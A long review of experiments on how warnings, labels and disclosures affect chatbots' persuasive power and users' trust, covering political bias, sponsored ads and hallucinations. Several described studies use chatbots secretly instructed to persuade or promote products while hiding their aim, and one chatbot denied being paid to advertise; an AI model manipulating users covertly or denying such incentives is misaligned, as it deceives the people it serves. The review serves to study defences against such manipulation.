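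Orchinik and Rand averaged the percentage reductions across topics, and attitudes shifted by very different amounts on different topics. In points, the average reduction was 2.1 and the average shift without a warning was 8.4, which would suggest a reduction of about a quarter. Their percentage is therefore not good evidence that this warning was nearly twice as powerful as DiGiuseppe and Robison's. Orchinik and Rand studied political attitudes, and they note that a warning might work differently for factual beliefs.

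The most likely reason Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked when DiGiuseppe and Robison's did not is that the two warnings told people different things. Respondents who read DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning, that developers try to keep ChatGPT balanced, learned only that it was imperfect. Orchinik and Rand's participants learned that the chatbot might be trying to change their minds. This is more useful to know because it gives people a reason to ask what the chatbot is leaving out.

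Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested the effect of linking a chatbot to a rival group without accusing it of bias. They told 403 American adults to expect a debate with a new model from either an American or a Chinese company. Everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against their view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Opinions moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, and its supposed nationality made no significant difference. People didn't argue back more against the supposedly Chinese model either.

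This suggests that people don't automatically resist a machine from a rival group. But the Chinese label apparently hadn't made the model seem less neutral, since participants rated the two models as about equally objective after the conversation. It had only made people trust the model's intentions somewhat less beforehand. The description they read praised the model's technology and gave no hint of propaganda. The study was also too small to detect a modest difference between the labels. It could rule out a difference of more than about 5 points, or half of the average shift, but it could have missed a loss of 28%, which would have been only about 3 points.

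Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, did include a chatbot from the participant's own party. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue that mattered to them and discuss it with GPT-4.1, which played a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Disagreement did not measurably change participants' positions, whichever party the chatbot claimed to support, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot is less persuasive when it claims to support the other party. The chatbot also played its partisan role openly, which is different from having a slant that someone else exposes.

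Participants who argued with a chatbot from the other party didn't feel colder towards that party than those who chatted with an agreeable one from their own. If anything, they felt slightly warmer, perhaps because Kim and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stay civil. So a chatbot's support for the other party doesn't necessarily make people hostile by itself, though an accusation of hidden bias might.

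### The missing human comparison

DiGiuseppe and Robison compared ChatGPT only with itself, so their result doesn't show that being called biased reduces an AI's influence more than a person's. Suppose a human economist had made the same arguments, and some respondents had read that she donated to the other party. If she lost 28% of her influence, as ChatGPT did, the accusation would have hurt ChatGPT no more than it hurt a human source. If she lost only 10%, because people had assumed from the start that she had political views, the difference would suggest that ChatGPT had benefited from seeming neutral.

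In research on other political messages, the loss of persuasiveness varies widely. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the published version of the study, cites experiments in which policy information persuaded partisans just as well when it conflicted with cues from their own party. It also cites a study by Jin Woo Kim, in which information about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, had an effect of 3 percentage points instead of 6 when the experiment first strengthened people's sense of party identity and then presented the information in an uncivil form. ChatGPT's loss of persuasiveness falls between these results, so its size is not peculiar to AI.

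### What the remaining persuasion depends on

Even after the strong warning, ChatGPT kept 72% of its effect, which people who think AI persuades by its arguments will cite as support. Those who think its influence is fragile will answer that a few sentences removed the other 28%, and that a real campaign would repeat the warning for years.

The percentage lost doesn't measure how much of the persuasion depended on trust, as the earlier model shows. In that model, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 and the chatbot's word together raise the voter's belief from 30% to 86% when she is 90% confident that the chatbot is neutral, but only to 69% when she is 50% confident. The rise shrinks from 56 points to 39, a loss of about 30%, but part of the remaining 39 points also depends on trust.

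Now suppose that the argument is much stronger, with a ratio of 7.5, and that the warning destroys all her confidence in the chatbot's neutrality. Her belief then rises to 76% instead of 94%. The rise shrinks from 64 points to 46, a loss of 28%, but this time the argument accounts for all of the remaining rise. The same percentage loss can therefore occur whether the chatbot still has some influence from seeming neutral, which a stronger attack would reduce, or has none.

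DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings used cautious phrases such as "subtle biases" and "might inadvertently", so few readers would have lost all confidence in the AI's neutrality. Researchers need to test a chatbot that people regard as one-sided to find out how much it can still influence them without any reputation for neutrality.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes close to such an experiment. At the end of a longer study, some participants talked to a chatbot that openly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Compared with people who chatted about autumn, they rated the chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased and 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them. Their views still moved 0.36 standard deviations towards its position.

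A chatbot can persuade people who consider it plainly biased, which is good evidence that arguments account for much of the persuasion. This doesn't rule out that perceived bias makes a chatbot less persuasive, because nobody heard the same arguments from a chatbot they considered neutral. Participants also rated the bias after the conversation, so some may have recognised it only after the chatbot had changed their views.

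### Being warned and noticing for oneself

Fisher and colleagues did not warn participants about the chatbots' slant. Participants discussed obscure topics with a chatbot, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and then played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. The slanted chatbots shifted both opinions and budgets, even against participants' own politics. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

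The 54% who noticed the slant moved about as much as the rest, which seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's result. But only about 25 people from each party noticed it in each version of the chatbot, so a 28% loss of persuasive effect could easily have gone undetected. Those who noticed may also have read more attentively, and so absorbed more of the argument even as they became suspicious. Or a chatbot that pushed harder may have been both more persuasive and easier to notice as slanted. In either case, noticing the slant could weaken its influence even if those who noticed moved as much as the others.

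People who said they knew more about AI than the general population appeared to be less affected, but this evidence is weak. Of about a dozen possible comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only for Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually support (p = .01). Two results from the budget task were in the same direction but not significant. Fisher and colleagues also describe adding knowledge to their analysis as a control variable. If they added it as a single term, it would show whether knowledgeable people shifted left or right overall, not whether they resisted the slant. They call the finding a hypothesis for others to test.

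A warning might protect people better than their own observation because it comes earlier. Someone who reads beforehand that a chatbot leans left can prepare objections and look for omissions from the first reply onwards. Someone who becomes suspicious in the third round has already taken in two rounds of argument and may not go back over them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warned respondents wrote longer and more argumentative replies, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by warning some people only after the conversation, just before they state their final view. If a late warning worked as well as an early one, people would be discounting the source rather than arguing better against it.

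Noticing a slant also teaches a user something different from being warned about one. A user who notices it learns that certain answers are one-sided, but she can still find their arguments good. A warning about training data or a chief executive's donations is about the source itself, so it casts doubt even on answers that look balanced. A warning also carries the authority of whoever gives it. In an experiment, the researchers give it, and some respondents may have resisted ChatGPT because they guessed that the researchers expected them to. The general warning also asked for caution and failed, so this explanation is less likely, though still possible.

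All of these experiments used American participants, and most divided them between two parties. In a country with six parties, a warning that a chatbot leans left would make its politics opposed to those of some voters and only loosely similar to those of others. Comparing these groups might help to separate the effect of lost neutrality from the effect of hostility toward the other side.

Slight suspicion of bias may make people less likely to use a chatbot later. In the main part of their study, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot quietly argue against some users' views on basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Compared with users of an unmodified chatbot, these users rated theirs 0.12 standard deviations more biased. They trusted it no less, but were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone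 else during the eight weeks, though the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

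## Experiments that reveal a hidden purpose or a paying sponsor

Whoever deploys a chatbot, such as a campaign or a shop, can make it argue for one side with a few lines of instructions that users never see, even if its training left it with no political slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about ChatGPT's training data and its maker's politics, but researchers can also tell people what a particular conversation is for.

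The law mostly deals with whether users know that a source is an AI, not whether they know its purpose. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. In the week before this requirement took effect, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which compared disclosing that a chatbot is an AI with disclosing its purpose.

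### One chatbot and three disclosures

The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,500 UK adults one of 60 policies and measured their support for it on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then argued for the policy over two to six rounds of conversation, which the researchers presented as outreach from a campaign. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. They chose policies on which an earlier experiment had found AI relatively persuasive, so the shifts in support are probably larger than they would be for politics in general.

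The three groups differed only in what the survey page showed them:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which explained that their partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation.
- The third group saw the same card with more on it. They read that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, what kinds of evidence it would use, and that it had orders not to mention its aim. The card also quoted from the instructions themselves.

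Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the purpose disclosure. After adjusting for people's starting views, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). Compared with the label alone, the purpose disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, or about half (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3 points).

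Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them almost no new information. Between 98% and 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the control group falsely remembered seeing a label. Labels on static text have also made little difference, but readers of static text often can't tell who wrote it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore limit their conclusion to direct conversations, excluding AI-written posts in a news feed.

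Identity labels also have purposes other than reducing persuasion. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) points out that people who don't realise they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information or fall for fraud. It proposes that chatbots say they are AI whenever a user asks, because the AI Act and California's BOT Act give little guidance on how to disclose this in a live conversation.

### What people did once they knew the aim

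After the conversation, people in the control group averaged about 4.6 out of 7 when asked whether they had noticed the chatbot trying to influence them. Many therefore suspected that it was trying to persuade them, at least in hindsight, but still moved 12.6 points. Disclosing the purpose raised this persuasion knowledge score by 0.71 points compared with the label. Knowing the aim for certain from the start seems to have protected people much better than suspecting it.

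Compared with people who saw only the label, those who knew the aim silently argued back more (0.49 points on a seven-point scale) and found the conversation more manipulative (0.62). They also felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100, but were not significantly angrier. Of those who knew the aim, 15.5% wrote a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, though outside an experiment many would probably have left the conversation.

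People who knew the aim also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. They considered its methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points out of 7) and scored 0.35 points higher on a measure of wanting to penalise it, which included whether the public should hold such organisations accountable. The AI label had no such effect, so a campaign that can choose what to disclose has an incentive to disclose only that the chatbot is AI.

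The purpose disclosure combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The orders may have been the most damaging, because they reveal dishonesty as well as partiality. Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't mention any such orders and still reduced persuasion, which suggests that disclosing the aim alone can have a large effect. But their experiment used different chatbots and topics. In a better test, one group would learn only the aim, another the aim and the method, and a third all three facts.

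### How much persuasion is left for the arguments

In the earlier model, a source that would make the same claim whether or not it was true can persuade only through its arguments. Anyone who believed the purpose disclosure was dealing with roughly such a source, and the group shown the disclosure still moved half as much as the others. But only 79% of that group correctly recalled it. If it had no effect on the rest, it reduced the shift among those who recalled it by about 8.6 points, to roughly a third of the full shift. By this reasoning, arguments accounted for roughly a third to a half of the chatbot's persuasion.

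This estimate could be too high or too low. Suspicious people may resist good arguments as well as bad ones, and some of the remaining shift still depended on trust in statistics that few people would check. Lost neutrality also can't explain all of the lost half, because the researchers had presented the chatbot as belonging to a campaign from the beginning.

Disclosing a flaw in an AI seems to have less effect than disclosing an aim behind it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on sycophantic AI, which flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. A plain AI label again made no detectable difference. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy made the AI seem less objective by 0.11 standard deviations and made people slightly less inclined to return to it, but had little effect on how far they accepted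 its advice. The drop was too small to be a good test of whether perceived objectivity matters, and people who learn that an AI agrees with them too readily may still enjoy the agreement.

More detailed disclosures can have larger effects. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For some of them, the interface identified manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained how they worked and named the hidden incentive behind them. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's aim than the others' did. They also rated the AI's advice as more biased and the AI as less reliable and less well-intentioned.

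This disclosure also combined several pieces of information, and a harmful aim is easier to reject than a policy proposal. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of the interface and found that they had little interest in the warnings when the manipulation was already obvious. The AI label in the British experiment had the same weakness, because people already knew what it disclosed.

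### Whether people notice a seller's influence

A chatbot with no political bias can still act against the user's interests for commercial reasons. *Ads in AI Chatbots* gives the example of a sponsored product that costs more than a rival but is otherwise equal. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the main AI platforms say their ads are clearly labelled and visually separate from the answer. Most experiments have tested a more intrusive format, in which the chatbot promotes a product within the answer.

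In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people in the UK to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels after up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4, had secret instructions to favour one of them. About 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it.

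The researchers had told everyone that the assistant worked for a seller who wanted to sell some books more than others. Even so, 39% didn't notice any steering. The steering also worked on those who did notice, though perhaps a little less well (p = 0.09). Knowing that a seller is behind the advice therefore doesn't make people immune to it. Because everyone was told about the seller, the experiment can't show whether telling them reduced the assistant's influence. The purchase was also hypothetical, and few people have much reason to resist a suggestion about which of two similar novels to read.

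In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 Americans do ordinary tasks, such as planning meals and drafting cover letters, with one of three chatbots. One had no ads, one wove product placements into its answers, and one did the same but added a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a typical placement, in which someone asks for a diet and exercise plan and the chatbot recommends a particular calorie-tracking app.

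Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link never noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. Some thought the chatbot mentioned companies such as LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. A paid placement can look like evidence of quality to someone who believes that a chatbot simply summarises what is known.

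### What a "Sponsored" label changes

The largest of these experiments is by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which the readers expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. A randomly chosen fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. Some people used a search engine that listed sponsored books first, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models.

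| How participants met sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

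The baseline for the second column is 20%, the share of people who would pick a sponsored book by chance. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling it to promote certain books nearly tripled the share of people who picked them, compared with the search engine. When the chatbot promoted books without trying to hide it, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, though most of those could say which books it had favoured. When it also tried to hide what it was doing, its effect above chance fell by about half, so a sponsor that wants to avoid exposure has to give up some sales.

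The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's effect, measured in points above chance, from 41.2 to 35.5, or by about 14%. The reduction wasn't statistically significant, but the true reduction could be larger. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.7-point difference runs from about −1 to 12.5 points, before any correction for multiple comparisons. At the top of that range, the warning and labels would remove 30% of the effect, about as much as DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong party warning did. The comparison is also less reliable because the two groups took part in separate rounds of the study a few weeks apart.

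How the models persuaded people helps explain why the labels had so little effect. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had added caveats about the unsponsored ones or described them flatly. A "Sponsored" label marks the book the chatbot praises but doesn't show that the chatbot is underselling the alternatives. In some conversations, the models presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

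After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then explained the whole experiment, identified the sponsored books and let people choose again. In all three groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The drop was as large among people who had seen the labels throughout as among people who had seen none. People who saw the labels had already been told which books were sponsored, but they learned from the explanation what the chatbot had been doing.

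A warning attached to the chatbot's behaviour may therefore work better than one attached to a product. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and favouring certain brands. For some participants, a separate program, shown as an animated dog, warned them whenever it detected one of the five. The warnings reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Neither briefing people in advance nor making them write a reply to each warning helped significantly.

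People who saw the successful warnings were no better at reporting manipulation than the others, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Perhaps the warnings made people more careful without teaching them to recognise the tactics. But each group had only about 30 people, and the result combines commercial bias with four other kinds of manipulation.

### Trust in the chatbot and in its other answers

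People say they dislike the idea of ads in AI answers. In an April 2025 survey of 48 people, reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called them unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Yet Tang and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, rated it as more credible and helpful when it contained unlabelled ads than when it contained none. Some had mistaken the advertisers' links for references.

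Participants rated GPT-4o lower on every measure when its ads carried a "Sponsored" link than when the same ads were unlabelled, but they still rated it as more credible and helpful than the version without ads. The label therefore seems to have removed only part of an undeserved advantage on those two qualities. The groups had about 30 people each, and half of those shown the label didn't notice it, so the results are weak evidence of how someone who fully understands the arrangement would respond.

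Those who did understand were often harsher. Some felt tricked, and about 18 people questioned the chatbot about the ads. One complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. Recommending an unsuitable app gives users reason to doubt the chatbot's judgment, but a denial like this also gives them reason to doubt its honesty.

Such doubts could spread to answers that nobody has paid for. If a user learns that a shoe company pays for a chatbot's recommendations, the payment alone gives her little reason to distrust the chatbot about tax cuts, because the company has no stake in tax policy. But she may also conclude that the developer is willing to sell influence over answers, and she can't see who else is buying. Labelling every paid answer might stop the doubts from spreading if she trusts the labels to be complete, but she has less reason to trust them if she has already caught one unlabelled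 ad.

No study has directly tested whether this happens. Tang and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot as a whole, and it advertised in every answer where the assigned product was even remotely relevant, so the ratings don't distinguish sponsored answers from others. The interviews in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) offer a hint. Some people who knew about paid results in search engines wondered whether websites also paid to appear in Microsoft's Copilot, often when a result didn't seem to fit their question. Apparently, an irrelevant answer can make people suspect a sponsor even when there is none.

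Salvi and colleagues' results contain another weak hint, which is that the explanation may have put some people off unsponsored books too. In the group whose chatbot had merely listed sponsored books first, the share keeping their book fell by 3.2 percentage points after the explanation, although only about 27% had chosen a sponsored one. If people at first kept both kinds of book about 35% of the time, and only those with sponsored books changed their minds, then about a third of those who had kept a sponsored book must have given it up. The same calculation gives only about a quarter for the group that the chatbot had openly tried to persuade. It would be odd for milder promotion to cause a stronger reaction, so some people probably gave up unsponsored books as well. The estimates are too imprecise to establish this, and giving up a book from the same conversation doesn't show that people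 would distrust the chatbot on an unrelated subject such as taxes.

### Political and commercial purposes

Disclosing a political purpose reduced persuasion by about 52% in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, while disclosing sponsorship reduced it by about 14% in Salvi and colleagues'. Allowing for sampling error, the reduction was roughly 34% to 71% in the first experiment and up to 30% in the second, with little or no overlap. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that people are more forgiving of commercial motives than political ones.

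The disclosures were unequal. The British participants read that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion, and in which direction. The book buyers learned that their chatbot would promote some products and saw which ones, but they didn't read its instructions or learn that it would talk down the alternatives. The outcomes, opinions about policy and choices of books, also differed. People who support or oppose a policy usually have reasons they can use to argue back, while people choosing among thousands of unfamiliar books have few. And since the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, a sponsored book was as likely to suit a buyer as any other, so she might lose nothing by accepting the suggestion.

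A less convincing explanation is that people may already expect a shop's assistant to sell them things, and so learn nothing from a "Sponsored" label, just as someone who knows she is talking to a chatbot learns nothing from an AI label. But fewer than one in four of the book buyers whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade, without labels, reported any bias, so most had not assumed that it was working for a sponsor.

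No direct test compares political and commercial purposes. Researchers could have a chatbot argue for a policy such as a tax on sugary drinks, telling some participants that a political party had paid for the chatbot and others that a maker of sugar-free drinks had. Both sponsors would want the same conclusion, and both groups would hear the same kinds of arguments. A third group could be told only that the chatbot carried ads for running shoes. If persuasion fell in that group too, a commercial motive would have made the chatbot less persuasive even though the advertiser had no interest in its answers.

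## Experiments on errors and hallucinations

A chatbot with no slant or sponsor can still lose credibility by being wrong. In the earlier model, errors weaken all of a source's claims, whichever side they favour. Psychologists were measuring how people react to machines' mistakes long before ChatGPT, often in experiments with statistical forecasting formulas.

### Seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read about past applicants, including their test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

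The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and then saw the true results. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants, and earned a $1 bonus for each chosen forecast that was within five percentiles of the true result.

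Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 2.49 out of 5, while people who had seen no forecasts rated it at 3.04. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

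Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The pattern held when the human forecaster was a stranger, and in a task about airline passengers where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

But the model earned a bonus of only $1.78 from ten forecasts, which means it came within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time. People who watched it therefore saw it miss repeatedly. Users of a chatbot that is usually right have a very different experience, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a sufficiently accurate algorithm would win people over.

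In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference among people who had seen no errors. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some read that this figure was the average of other people's estimates, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. People moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards other people's.

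The same preference appeared in forecasts of which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive. It weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the human. People seem to favor an algorithm at first, but seeing it make mistakes can end that preference. This doesn't always happen, since Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

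### Blaming AI in general

An error by one chatbot could also damage the reputation of others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures in public services, such as wrongly cutting someone's disability benefits. Some participants learned that an AI system had failed, and others that a person had. Participants generalised the failure more from one AI system to another than from one person to another.

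Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems are much alike. People tend to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group are, and participants regarded algorithms as outsiders. When rating how far they belonged to the same group as an algorithm or a person, they averaged 1.86 out of 7 for an algorithm and 5.34 for a person.

The failures in these experiments included biased decisions as well as mistakes, so suspicion of bias may also spread from one system to another. But citizens can't choose which system handles their benefits and rarely see two side by side. Someone who uses several chatbots has more chance to learn that the chatbots differ, and may blame only the one that erred.

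The kind of mistake also matters. *Human Learning about AI*, a 2024 paper, finds that people treat an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans as highly informative about its overall performance. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may therefore lose more credibility than one that gets a tax statistic wrong, even though miscounting letters is poor evidence of how well it handles economics.

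### What exposed errors cost a chatbot

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues is the closest modern counterpart to Dietvorst's studies. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser, either an LLM or another participant, and learned the right answer after each conversation. On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer either every time or half the time. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

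| Adviser | Persuaded on the first question, before any record | Persuaded on the last, after two errors in four | Persuaded on the last, after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| Human | 50% | 45% | 51% |

The first column shows people whose adviser would be wrong half the time. All the figures come from questions on which the adviser and the participant disagreed.

The LLM was 35 points less persuasive after two exposed errors than with a perfect record, while the gap for human advisers was only 6 points. This fits Dietvorst's finding that people penalize machines more than humans for mistakes. But the LLM was more persuasive than the humans when both had perfect records, and even after its errors it persuaded people at least as often as the humans did.

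The experiment doesn't show that people judge the same mistake more harshly when a machine makes it. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was human or an LLM. Nearly all of those with an LLM recognised it as AI, but about half of those with a human also thought they had an AI. The human advisers also often explained correct answers badly, so participants may have given them little credit for a perfect record.

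Giving reasons didn't do much to offset the LLM's past errors either. In the third experiment, people who knew that the adviser had been wrong four times followed its bare hints 6% of the time, compared with 25% when it had always been right. In conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. A bad record therefore reduced how often people followed the adviser by roughly three-quarters with hints and by more than two-thirds in conversation.

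According to the earlier model, an answer with reasons should stay more persuasive after a loss of trust than a bare verdict. However, the adviser argued for a false answer on the last question, so many of its reasons were false too. Someone who no longer trusted its facts had little reason to be persuaded. A chatbot with sound arguments might keep more of its influence.

Outside experiments, reactions to hallucinations vary widely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of the users surveyed said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known about hallucinations and probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Many users said they trusted an LLM less when the stakes were high.

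In the small pilot for *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of cybersecurity advice, one participant stopped trusting a chatbot altogether after bad advice. Another doubted the advice but followed it anyway. People can therefore rely on a chatbot more or less than their stated trust suggests.

The source of a correction may matter too. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own mistake kept its reputation for expertise and trustworthiness, but one corrected by a webpage or another chatbot did not.

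### Early errors and admitted doubt

None of these experiments varied when an error occurred while keeping the number of errors the same. Theories of learning differ on what would happen. In the Bayesian model, each answer multiplies the user's odds and the order makes no difference, so an error on the first of five answers should leave her with the same final trust as an error on the fifth.

Many psychologists instead use a model in which people move their trust part of the way towards each new result. Suppose trust starts at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each answer moves it 30% of the way to 1 if right or to 0 if wrong. One error followed by four correct answers leaves trust at 0.89. Four correct answers followed by one error leave it at 0.67. In this model, a late error leaves trust lower than an early one, at least until more correct answers restore it.

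Early errors could still do more lasting damage, because a user who gives up on a chatbot never sees its later correct answers. Dietvorst's participants faced a similar problem because they had to choose one forecaster for all ten remaining applicants. Jones and colleagues asked their questions in random order, so their public data on advisers that were right half the time could be used for a first comparison of early and late errors, though the groups would be small.

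An error should damage users' trust less if the chatbot admitted it was uncertain. A perfectly calibrated chatbot that says it is 60% sure will be wrong four times in ten, so a single mistake is weak evidence against it. If it says it is 95% sure, it should be wrong only one time in twenty, so a user who remembers how confident it sounded has reason to judge that mistake more harshly.

This works only if a model's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) examined how five commercial LLMs expressed uncertainty and found calibration errors of up to 44%, so users often can't rely on the confidence these models express. The paper also warns that trust, once lost, may not return.

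Visible uncertainty can discourage people from checking an AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing an LLM's uncertainty about different parts of its answer. When the display marked uncertainty about individual relationships stated in the answer, people did fewer internet searches and checked fewer links, apparently relying on the markings instead. That might preserve trust by leaving errors undiscovered. To test whether visible uncertainty also makes people more forgiving of errors they find, researchers would have to give the same wrong answer confidently to some people and hesitantly to others, reveal the mistake, and measure how much each group relied on the next answer.

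### Being warned of errors and meeting one

Companies usually deal with hallucinations by warning about them. Two experiments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested whether warnings protect people from a particular falsehood. Participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

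In the first experiment, with 603 people, some read a passage beforehand explaining that AI can reflect human biases and produce false claims. Others saw ChatGPT's ordinary disclaimer afterwards, that it can make mistakes. In the second, with 620 people, the passage was longer and also warned of invented evidence and malicious users. This time the article did contain fake experts and statistics. Some people read a correction afterwards saying that the article's evidence was largely incorrect and summarising criticisms of the theory.

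The published test statistics make it possible to estimate how much of the article's influence each measure removed:

| What people read | Influence removed | General trust in AI-generated information |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (first experiment) | about 10%, not significant | No significant change |
| Passage on bias and error (first experiment) | about 11%, not significant | Lower |
| Longer passage (second experiment) | about 30%, not significant | Lower |
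| Correction (second experiment) | about 43% | No significant change |
| Longer passage and correction (second experiment) | about 76% | Lower |

These results are weaker evidence against warnings than they appear. The 30% reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .071), but it is about as large as the one DiGiuseppe and Robison got from their strong party warning, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 60%. The correction did not do significantly better than the longer passage. But the shorter passage lowered trust and barely reduced the article's influence, so distrusting AI in general was not enough to stop the article from influencing people. The researchers suggest that people who doubted the article may not have known enough economics to find its flaws.

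The correction, which showed people that ChatGPT had misled them, had almost the opposite effect. It made them agree less with the article but did not significantly lower their trust in AI.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of LLMs, and the rest only a generic disclaimer. The cards lowered trust in LLMs for health information by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about when to rely on an LLM. People who knew less about AI trusted it more to begin with, and the cards reduced their trust more.

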